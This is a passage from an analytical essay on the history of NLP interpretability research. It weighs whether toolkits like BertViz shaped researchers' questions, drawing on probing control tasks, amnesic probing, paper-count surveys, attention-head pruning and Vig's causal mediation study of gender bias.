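A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the grammar task and 92.8% on the nonsense task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 4.5. It beat the smaller probe by just 0.1 points on grammar, but by 21.6 points on nonsense. Many researchers used probes of this kind, and Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the usual method of restraining them, didn't reliably help. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on grammar.

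Selectivity can reverse a conclusion drawn from probing accuracy. Researchers had concluded that ELMo's first layer represented parts of speech better than its second, because they were slightly easier to decode from the first (97.2% accuracy against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy arises because word identity is easier to decode from it. A version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers still reached 96.3% accuracy.

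Toolkit builders adopted control tasks fairly quickly. In 2021, Alammar used random tags as a control task with Ecco and found a selectivity of 6.1 points for the vectors entering BERT's first layer.

Some researchers disputed this remedy. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report how accuracy trades off against the probe's complexity, because any single score is easy to game. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the logic of control tasks. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. That suggested the method was unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated that it was selective. The hidden states may themselves help predict random tags, so the control score may not measure the probe alone.

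Control tasks have nevertheless become standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for judging a probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task almost unchanged.

Others have adapted the idea to new problems. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA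 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Information the model doesn't need

High selectivity makes it more likely that the information is in the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with a large inference dataset. They trained models on only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of the full dataset, then probed both sets of models for tense.

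For one LSTM-based model, past-tense training made almost no difference to how accurately the probe identified tense. Its accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for this model fell to about 63%, still above chance and still much the same with either kind of training. They then built an artificial task in which the model had to compare only the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained *c* with accuracy well above chance, although *c* was irrelevant to the task.

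Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this useless information. This suggests that some probing results may occur because large networks have room to store useless information.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probing can't identify what a model relies on, and that failing to find a property may be more informative than finding it. They still see a use for probes when someone plans to reuse the hidden states for another task, because then the information only needs to be present. They point to interventions on hidden states as a way to find out what a model uses, including the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had just applied to language models.

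### Amnesic probing

A month later, in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to erase a property from BERT's hidden states, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

The method first trains a linear probe for the property, say part of speech. The probe's weights pick out directions in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. The next step is to remove those directions. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new hidden state is

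$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$, which removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged. A new probe can often still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the two steps until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's final layer, which predicts words.

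Removing many directions from a hidden state damages it, whatever those directions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
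|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Broad parts of speech were only a little easier to find, but erasing them lowered performance by about 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues report no significant correlation between probing accuracy and importance. With only six properties, they could easily have missed a real correlation, but the phrase-boundary result still shows that high probing accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses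 a property.

The drop to 7.1% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it appears, because removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also ran the experiment with the words masked, as in BERT's training. Accuracy then started at about 57%, and removing grammatical relations lowered it exactly as much as removing random directions did. Erasing information about the ends of phrases now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may make some use of that information after all when it has to guess a word.

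Amnesic probing erases only what a linear probe can detect, and it may also remove related information. A property that is useless in the final layer may have been used in earlier layers, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain their result for phrase boundaries. Still, the method's results are general and causal, and premise 4 is that such results are neglected. One could use the same method to erase information about singular and plural from BERT's hidden states and test whether it still gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*.

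### How soon the critics came

The dates only partly support the idea that toolkits misdirected researchers for a long time. If they did, we would expect the mistakes to have gone unchallenged for years after the toolkits appeared.

| Quantity | Early use on language | Early software for it | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Pictures of translations, 2014 | Jones's visualisation, 2017 | Jain and Wallace, February 2019; Serrano and Smith, June 2019 |
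| Saliency | Gradients for words, 2016 | AllenNLP Interpret, 2019 | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 (images); Bastings and colleagues, November 2021 (text) |
| Probing | Word vectors, 2015; deep networks, 2016 | SentEval's probing tasks, 2018 | Hewitt and Liang, September 2019; Ravichander and colleagues, May 2020; Elazar and colleagues, June 2020 |

In each case the practice came before the software, so the toolkits can't have started it, though they may have spread it. Critiques of attention and probing appeared within about two years of the software in the table. For saliency, the warning from image research came a year before AllenNLP Interpret, whose three methods didn't include guided backpropagation. But the test of saliency on text with planted words didn't appear until 2021.

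Many of the critics had earlier used or endorsed the methods they criticized. Byron Wallace had made the claim about attention that he later attacked, and Yonatan Belinkov had published probing studies before he helped to show what probes can't do. Jasmijn Bastings recommended saliency methods in 2020 and exposed their failures a year later. Shared software also made criticism easier. Wiegreffe and Pinter could answer Jain and Wallace in six months partly because they had the original code. This history counts against the idea that convenient tools kept researchers from seeing the tools' faults.

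Published critiques are weaker evidence about what ordinary users did, because a critique corrects a practice only if people read it and change their habits. The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that many interpretability papers still claimed more than their methods allowed. The corrections were also slow for NLP, where models were replaced within a few years. By the time Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for ELMo appeared, many researchers had already moved on to probing BERT.

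## How often researchers asked each kind of question

The streetlight argument is meant to explain why NLP interpretability has too many studies of single examples and too few causal ones. Two surveys that sorted papers in the field by type can be used to check whether this pattern exists, but the survey with the more dramatic result is the weaker evidence.

### Forty-six papers out of fifty

Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on explainable AI from about seven years of the main NLP conferences, with at least two reviewers classifying each paper. They found that 46 explained single predictions and only 4 explained a model's behaviour as a whole.

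That 92% partly reflects how Danilevsky and colleagues chose their papers, so it doesn't prove that the toolkits shaped researchers' questions. They looked for papers that justify a model's predictions to an end user and deliberately left out work that explains a model's behaviour in general, which they point out makes the low number of global papers unsurprising. Most probing studies would not have qualified. They also suggest that a search for explainability papers misses work on decision trees and rule-based systems, which are explainable as a whole, because researchers who use them seldom describe their work as explainability.

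The survey is more useful as a description of how people explained single predictions. In 29 of the 50 papers, the explanation was a set of importance scores for words or other features, always shown as saliency highlighting. Evaluation was informal or missing in 32 of the 50.

### Two thousand abstracts

Calderon and Reichart searched much more broadly. Using the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, they retrieved 14,676 papers whose title or abstract contained both a language-technology term, such as *BERT*, and an interpretability term, such as *explanation*. They then used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to filter the papers for relevance and label each one's field, method and scope, based on its title and abstract. They ran the model three times per paper and took the majority answer. This left 2,009 papers, 1,495 of them in NLP.

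Within NLP, 57.3% of the papers were local, meaning they focused on single examples, and 42.7% were global. Only 5.2% used causal methods.

The slight lean may have nothing to do with attention maps or saliency. Calderon and Reichart counted 222 NLP papers on natural language explanations, in which a model writes out reasons for its own answer or picks out the passage that supports it. Such papers explain one prediction at a time, but their explanations aren't attention weights, saliency scores or probing accuracies. Suppose that all 222 had the label "local". Removing them leaves

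$$\frac{857 - 222}{1495 - 222} = \frac{635}{1273} \approx 49.9\%$$

so the remaining papers divide almost evenly between local and global.

The scope labels are also rough. One of the two researchers labelled 100 papers by hand and agreed with Gemini about scope on 81 of them. Gemini had answered "unknown" for most of the other 19, and excluding those papers, they agreed on 92%. If the remaining 8% of errors were all in the same direction, the true local share could be from about 49% to 65%.

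For many of the papers whose scope was unknown, Calderon and Reichart filled in the usual scope of the paper's method. They labeled feature attribution, which scores the importance of each input word, as local, and probing and mechanistic interpretability as global. A study that averaged saliency over a whole corpus could therefore be labeled local, and one that patched activations for a single prompt could be labeled global.

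### What counted as causal

The 5.2% looks more reliable, because the human and Gemini agreed about causality on all 100 papers. However, a random sample of that size would contain only four or five causal papers, so it can't show much about how many Gemini missed. Both also applied the same narrow criterion, whether the abstract "mentions the interpretability method is causal-based", and Gemini's instructions didn't define "causal-based".

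An ablation study can easily fail that test because its abstract may describe an intervention without using the word "causal". For example, it might report that accuracy barely changed when researchers removed half of a model's attention heads. In the instructions, patching was an example of mechanistic interpretability, and perturbation (altering the input) was an example of feature attribution. A paper with either label could also count as causal, but nothing in the instructions suggested that it should.

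Some ablation studies may not have reached Gemini because the search keywords did not include "ablation", "probing", "attention" or "analysis". For example, the search would have missed a paper on pruning attention heads if its abstract discussed only speed and accuracy.

Labellers can miss interventions even when they have access to the full text. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, a language model read papers on mechanistic interpretability and classified the evidence behind each claim. A check of 43 claims found two whose methods the model had misclassified because it missed an intervention such as an ablation. In the final count, 150 of the 186 claims rested on interventions. The sample wasn't representative and included many studies of circuits, but the result makes 5.2% look low for a field in which about one paper in nine was mechanistic.

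The table below gives a rough estimate of how much the definition matters. It starts with the 5.2%, or about 78 papers, and adds whole categories from Calderon and Reichart's data. Each row after the first is a maximum, because it counts every added paper as causal and none as already included in the original 78.

| Papers treated as causal | Maximum number | Share of NLP papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions a causal-based method | 78 | 5.2% |
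| Also all mechanistic interpretability | 245 | 16.4% |
| Also all counterfactuals, adversarial attacks and diagnostic test sets | 422 | 28.2% |
| Also all feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP | 978 | 65.4% |

The last row counts far too much work as causal, since feature attribution includes attention maps. Including feature attribution still has some basis, because gradients and LIME both measure the effect of a change to the input. Anyone who says that NLP interpretability was overwhelmingly non-causal has to decide whether such methods count as causal.

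Premise 4 of the streetlight argument is about studies that are both general and causal. Feature attribution adds few of those because it mostly explains single predictions, so the third row is a better upper limit on their share. That limit is still generous, because many adversarial attacks are local too. By Calderon and Reichart's labels, the share of papers that are both global and causal is between zero and 5.2%. Their published tables report the two properties separately, but anyone can count the overlap in their online data. General causal work was clearly a minority interest, but it is much less clear whether it made up 3% of papers or 20%.

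### Feature attribution before the toolkits

Calderon and Reichart found that feature attribution gradually fell from about 45% of NLP interpretability papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Most of the toolkits came out between 2019 and 2021, so its share was highest before most of them existed. If the toolkits had drawn researchers towards saliency and attention, that share should have grown after they came out.

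This is a problem for premise 2, that toolkits changed researchers' questions. A supporter could reply that older software had this effect. Deep learning frameworks already computed gradients automatically, and researchers had been drawing attention heatmaps since 2014. Danilevsky and colleagues describe heatmaps as the standard way to display attention by 2020, and most of their examples come from papers that predate BertViz. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar chronology, in which early work on explaining NLP models concentrated on local feature attribution and toolkits such as Captum later standardised the methods.

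The reply makes the timing fit, but it bases the streetlight argument on training frameworks and the design of the Transformer. The argument is then about deep learning in general, and the interpretability toolkits play only a small part in it.

The number of papers on a topic can also grow while its share falls. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Even if feature attribution's whole decline from 45% to 30% had happened within those three years, the number of attribution papers would have risen from about 40 to 48.

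But AI research was growing overall. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers from five major AI conferences, including ACL. The annual total rose 90%, from 6,389 in 2020 to 12,121 in 2023. If the number of papers on a topic rose from 40 to 48 over the same period, that 20% increase would hardly suggest that toolkits were attracting people to the topic.

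The decline doesn't mean that researchers were giving up attribution for causal work, either. Natural language explanations grew from about 10% to about 25% of papers over the same seven years, as language models became better at writing. If we leave those papers out, feature attribution falls only from half of the remainder to two fifths:

$$\frac{45}{100-10} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \frac{30}{100-25} = 40\%$$

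Something other than toolkits clearly changed the shares a lot. The toolkits may still have slowed the decline, and nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys suggest that the balance has shifted towards studying models' internals. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used another version of Gemini to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences. They compared 25 of its answers with their own and agreed with 88% of them. One question asked whether a paper was primarily about feature attribution, and another asked whether it was primarily about mechanistic interpretability.

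| Conference | Feature attribution | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18.4% to 11.1% | 17.7% to 23.4% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 23.7% to 24.7% | 7.9% to 17.3% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 15.2% to 15.3% | 19.6% to 30.1% |

The mechanistic share rose at all three conferences within a year, while the feature attribution share fell only at NeurIPS. The papers from these conferences cover images and other data as well as text. Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 108 papers from ACL 2025, where 26.8% were mechanistic and 8.9% were about feature attribution. In Calderon and Reichart's data for 2015 to 2024, the shares were 11.2% and 32.8%.

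The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Calderon and Reichart searched all of NLP and gave each paper one method label, while Moshkovitz and colleagues searched one conference with fewer keywords and let the categories overlap. The 8.9% figure for ACL 2025 also represents only about ten papers. Even so, different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar trend with a different method, extracting topics from titles and keywords. By their count, mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold to 100 papers at the five conferences in 2025. The conferences' total output rose by only about 60% between 2023 and 2025.

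None of these researchers counted causal papers, and not all mechanistic methods are causal. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide mechanistic methods into those that observe a model and those that intervene in it, and many popular ones only observe. The logit lens, for example, translates a hidden state from the middle of a model into the words the model would predict at that point, without changing anything. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, also don't intervene unless the researcher then alters the features.

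The share of interpretability papers that do causal work has probably risen, but nobody has measured by how much. Four fifths of the claims in Joshi and colleagues' sample relied on interventions. If four fifths of mechanistic papers did too, those papers would have made up about 21% of interpretability papers at ACL 2025, compared with about 9% in Calderon and Reichart's data. This is a guess based on a sample of claims, not papers, and it leaves out other kinds of causal work.

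The choice of search terms could also distort the trend. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They warn that such a search misses similar work that goes by another name and anything posted only on blogs and forums. In other databases, the same phrase also returns medical research on disease mechanisms. Some of the apparent growth may come from researchers adopting a fashionable label or moving from blogs to conferences. In that case, early causal work by the mechanistic community would be missing from the counts for the years when the toolkits are supposed to have suppressed it.

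### Why the counts don't identify a cause

A low share of causal papers would be consistent with toolkits steering researchers away from interventions, but also with few researchers wanting to do interventions in the first place. Khanbayov and Kurban decline to explain the growth they measured across more than 80,000 papers. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because there is no comparison group of NLP researchers who worked in the same years without BertViz.

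In Calderon and Reichart's data on fields outside NLP, 66.5% of the interpretability papers in healthcare were local, compared with 25.0% in neuroscience. Both groups could use much of the same software for free. Calderon and Reichart attribute the difference to the fields' aims, since doctors and patients want to understand individual decisions, whereas neuroscientists study how brains process language in general. This favours the demand-side view, but there were few neuroscience papers, and researchers in different fields also learn to use different packages.

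The data don't show which papers used a toolkit, because Gemini's instructions covered only methods, not software. Even with that information, a link between saliency toolkits and saliency papers would be hard to interpret, because people who want saliency scores are the most likely to install a saliency toolkit.

In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, 91% of the respondents who worked on interpretability and analysis said that such research gave them ideas for their own. A toolkit could therefore influence researchers who never installed it, through papers that used it. A popular paper written without any toolkit could also influence other researchers.

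Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used explainability methods, mostly academics, why they chose a method, and allowed more than one answer. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited by 52.9%, popularity by 47.1%, and rigorous research behind the method by only 29.4%. Convenience evidently affects which method people use, at least in this small and recent group, which wasn't limited to NLP. We can't tell from the answers whether people also got their research question from the software package.

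## The case that tools followed researchers' interests

If toolkits served interests that researchers already had, papers showing those interests should predate the software. Publication dates can test this more directly than paper counts. Papers showing an interest in attention began to appear about five years before BertViz.

### From word alignment to BertViz

Researchers in machine translation had long matched the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, a task called word alignment. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau et al., 2014) displayed the model's attention in grids meant for inspecting this alignment, which anyone who knew some French could check. In one grid, the model produces *zone économique européenne* by attending to *Area*, then *Economic*, then *European*, the reverse of their English order. In another, it attends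 to both *the* and *man* when it translates *the*, which makes sense because French has four words for *the* and the choice depends on the noun.

A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) included its own attention grids and acknowledged that they were less sharp than Bahdanau's. Translation research also raised doubts about such grids. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a traditional alignment program and found that attention sometimes focused on different words.

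Llion Jones, one of the Transformer's inventors, created the viewer that BertViz extended in 2019. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (June 2019), Vig and Belinkov used BertViz for individual examples but calculated their own statistics for 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently because heads attend there when the input contains nothing relevant to them. With that token excluded, one head gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21%.

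The attention head that matched grammatical relations most often, 42% of the time, attended to the previous word. Neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so the head could score well without responding to grammar. Vig was pursuing a general question, whether attention follows grammar, within weeks of releasing a tool for looking at single examples.

The builders of exBERT also drew on earlier research. Hoover and colleagues liken their tool to the corpus-wide analysis that Clark and colleagues had published a few months earlier, and they wanted to combine such "static" analysis with interactive exploration. Hugging Face, as described earlier, adapted its features for inspecting BERT from the research code of Michel and colleagues.

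In all these cases a study came before the tool, which is good evidence that the toolkits didn't create the interest in attention. It is much weaker evidence about how far that interest would have spread without them, because a tool built after the early studies can still lead to many more.

### Five interviews

Most toolkit builders give only a general account of what their users wanted, but Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) interviewed five NLP researchers and reviewed the recent literature before designing *T3-Vis*, a tool for people who adapt Transformers to new tasks. In an open-ended question, they asked what information the researchers would like "to see and explore" if given a visualisation tool to speed up their work.

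Li and colleagues drew up five requirements from the answers and the literature. Users should be able to explore hidden states, examine attention patterns, find out which heads matter and what happens without them, see which input words matter, and identify training examples that are unusual or mislabelled. The researchers turned these requirements into nine questions to be answered with the tool, two about the whole dataset, three about single examples and four about both. The finished tool lets a user click on an attention head to remove it and see the effect on a chosen example.

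The tool's design process fits the demand-side view very well. The requirements include a causal one, and the questions extend beyond single examples. When Li and colleagues demonstrated the tool to 20 NLP researchers, most of the praise was for its attention display, particularly on long documents, and some also liked the saliency map.

But the interview question presupposed a visualisation tool, so the five researchers' answers were bound to be about things they could look at. Nobody asked them what they wanted to know about Transformers before mentioning software. Li and colleagues also merged the interviews with the literature, so a reader can't tell whether any of the five asked for head removal. The interviews show that the builders consulted their users, but by 2021 anyone working on Transformers had probably seen an attention map, so the users' wishes may have come partly from earlier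 tools.

### Causal studies without a toolkit

Researchers published at least four causal studies of language models between August 2018 and May 2019, before software for such work existed, and developed the methods themselves. This suggests that the lack of software did not keep researchers from asking causal questions.

In the prize-winning *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on a recurrent network's internal values to detect whether a subject was singular or plural. When the network went on to choose the wrong verb form, this information was often already faulty at the subject, well before any misleading noun appeared.

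So the researchers paused the network just after the subject and used a probe to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then adjusted the network's internal values slightly to bring the probe's prediction closer to the right answer, and let the network continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense made by replacing the words with random ones of the same type.

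The first gain amounts to only three more correct answers, 35 instead of 32, on a set of 41 natural sentences. On the 369 nonsense sentences, the gain is about 18. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, so it can't repair a network in ordinary use. But it does show that the network relied at least partly on the information the probe had found.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for individual neurons that behaved alike across several separately trained translation models, reasoning that whatever several models learn independently is probably important. Setting the top 10% of these neurons to zero in an English-to-Spanish model lowered its BLEU score, the standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Doing the same to the bottom 10% lowered it by only 2 or 3.

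The other two studies came out in May 2019, a month after the first BertViz preprint. Michel and colleagues switched off attention heads in BERT and in a translation model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. They first used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each head contributed to the model's predictions. They then looked at attention maps, mainly those of the highest-ranked heads, and proposed three jobs that heads might do: pointing to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation, or picking out the rarest word in the sentence. Next they tested these ideas on a large set of sentences. In the English-to-Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their direct objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always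 guessing the most common position.

Voita and colleagues tested whether the remaining heads were redundant by giving every head a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate. With 38 of the 48 gates closed, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU. The gates on heads with recognisable jobs closed last. Since that part of the model kept learning as its heads were removed, the surviving heads may have taken over work from the others. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model can work with, which may be fewer than it originally used.

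*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still relies on both pruning studies as evidence that many heads are redundant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, which needs roughly one head for each hidden feature in its data and can do without the rest.

| Date | Work | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Attention grids for single translations |
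| 2017 | Jones's viewer | Attention display for the Transformer |
| August 2018 | Giulianelli and colleagues | Intervention on hidden states |
| November 2018 | Bau and colleagues | Intervention on neurons |
| April 2019 | BertViz preprint | Attention display for BERT and GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | Michel and colleagues; Voita and colleagues | Removal of attention heads |
| June 2019 | Clark and colleagues; Vig and Belinkov | Attention statistics for many sentences |
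| Later in 2019 | exBERT | Attention display with a corpus search |
| 2021 | T3-Vis | Attention display with head removal |

The dates show that researchers could ask causal questions without a toolkit, but not how many others gave up because they had none, since researchers don't publish papers about failing to write a hook. There are also only four studies, and in 2020 Vig and his co-authors still described causal approaches in NLP as very recent.

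The table also poses a problem for the demand-side view. By mid-2019 two research groups had published striking results about removing heads, and toolkit builders knew of them, since Hoover and colleagues cite Voita's study in the exBERT paper. If builders simply built tools for what researchers were already doing, someone should soon have added head removal to an attention viewer. Yet when Li and colleagues compared T3-Vis with five earlier tools in 2021, four of the five displayed attention and none could remove a head. The Hugging Face library could, but it had no display. Perhaps builders thought that anyone who wanted to remove heads would be happy to write code, or perhaps they modeled their viewers on earlier ones, as the feedback view would predict.

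### The doctor and the nurse

Vig's own work on gender bias is the best-documented case of a researcher moving from a display to a causal study.

In the BertViz paper, Vig prompted the smaller GPT-2 with "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and with the same text ending in *He*. After *She*, the model wrote "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", as if the nurse were answering. After *He*, it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", as if the doctor were still speaking. In BertViz, the attention head described earlier likewise linked *She* with *nurse* and *He* more with *doctor*.

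From the beginning, Vig promoted the tool partly as a way to detect bias. The April preprint, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), lists detecting bias first among three uses for the tool, and Vig's conference poster gave the example its own heading. But the example couldn't show that the head caused the model's choice. Vig wrote only that it *may* encode bias, and for future work he proposed letting users modify attention or edit neurons. For neurons he cited Bau and colleagues, whose section on controlling translations began with an example about a doctor and a nurse. Google Translate had translated the single Turkish pronoun for *he* and *she* as *he* for a doctor and *she* for a nurse. When Bau and colleagues changed the five neurons most closely tied to gender in their own English-to-Spanish model, the translation took the intended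 gender only 21% of the time.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect one through the aspirin. In the language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

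### Direct and indirect effects

One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives *he* a probability of 3.1% as the next word and *she* 22.4%. Vig and colleagues use the ratio of the less stereotypical word to the more stereotypical one, so here

$$y = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

When they replace *nurse* with *man*, the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93.

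To find out how much of this passes through a particular neuron, they separate the text from the neuron's value. Write $y(\text{text}, z)$ for the ratio when the model reads one word but the neuron takes the value $z$, which may come from a run on the other word. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1$$

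To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues give the model *man* but hold the neuron at its value for *nurse*. To measure the indirect effect, they give the model *nurse* and set only the neuron to its value for *man*, which is an activation patch. For example, if patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5. They average each effect over all their prompts, which makes the result general as well as causal.

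To study neurons, the researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For attention heads, they used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two existing test sets for gender bias, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation *was caring* implies that *she* is the nurse, and *was screaming* implies that she is the farmer. The researchers changed *she* to *he*, recorded how each head distributed its attention from the pronoun, and copied one head's attention weights at a time back into the run with *she*. A BertViz user who had seen the doctor and nurse example would want to run nearly the same experiment.

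### What the causal study found

In the smaller GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads changed the model's preference as much as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so part of what they did cancelled out.

Neurons were different. Patching about 4% of them was enough to match the effect of patching every neuron at once, but their separate effects did not add up to the combined effect. In the smaller GPT-2, the individual effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all the neurons together. A researcher who patched one neuron at a time and summed the results would have missed almost all of the combined effect.

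Larger models generally showed more bias on the sentences from Winobias. The average total effect was 0.12 for the smallest GPT-2, with 82 million parameters, and 1.05 for the largest, with 1.6 billion. The second-smallest model scored 0.25, and an untrained copy of it scored 0.07. These averages leave out sentences where the effect was negative or very small, so they overstate the bias in a typical sentence. The results for BERT and two similar models were mixed, and depended partly on how the researchers scored continuations of several words.

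A more basic weakness of the neuron experiment is that the neurons that stand out may represent gender in general as well as the stereotype. The word *man* should make *he* more likely whether or not the model associates nurses with women. A perfectly fair model would give *he* and *she* equal chances after *nurse*, for a ratio of 1, but replacing *nurse* with *man* would still produce a total effect of about 12. The attention experiment avoids this problem because a model without stereotypes should be no more likely to link *she* to the nurse than to link *he* to the nurse.

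### Did the display delay the causal question?

In their 2020 paper, Vig and colleagues found that head 10 in layer 5 was among the three heads with the largest indirect effects on Winobias. They note that Vig's earlier paper had already connected this head with pronouns "based on visual inspection". A head picked at random from the 144 would have had a 2% chance of being in the top three. Vig had evidently found something real by using the display, although authors are more likely to mention a guess that proved right than one that didn't.

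The paper does not credit BertViz with the question itself. Its introduction starts from the limits of two other approaches. Probes find information that the model may not use, and behavioural tests don't reveal which components are responsible for the behaviour. It then presents gender bias as a known problem, citing 2016 work on word vectors. Among the co-authors, Yonatan Belinkov had helped to edit neurons in the study by Bau and colleagues, and Sebastian Gehrmann had worked on LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT. The causal question could easily have reached Vig through Belinkov, with whom he was already working in June 2019.

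BertViz's display probably helped Vig, and it is hard to argue that it held him back. He had listed manipulation as a next step when he released the tool, and about a year later he was doing it on a much larger scale than one head and two prompts. At most, the lack of a switch for manipulating heads in BertViz kept him from testing that one head in 2019, on the day he found it.

Vig's case is weak evidence about other BertViz users, though. Vig could program every part of the experiment and had colleagues who knew the causal literature. Someone who used BertViz to make a figure for a paper on sentiment analysis didn't have the same reasons to go further, or the same help. We would need to know how many such users saw a suspicious attention head and didn't investigate it to tell whether the display delayed them.

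### Linguistics, users and reviewers

If researchers' interests came before their tools, linguistics is the most obvious source of those interests. Giulianelli and colleagues introduce agreement between subject and verb as a classic example of structure in language and trace it to Noam Chomsky's 1957 work. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) takes its questions from the grammar of Basque, which marks the roles of nouns with case endings. The study trains a recurrent network to restore missing endings, then uses probes to test whether the network has also learned case, number and parts of speech. A linguist might well have asked that question in any decade, and no toolkit would have prompted it. Linguistics can also explain why probing became popular, since grammarians had already labelled large collections of text with the properties that probes need.

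Researchers' interests can't explain everything. A theory of grammar gives a researcher a reason to ask whether a network represents plural subjects, but no particular reason to stop at a correlation, and Giulianelli and colleagues went beyond one.

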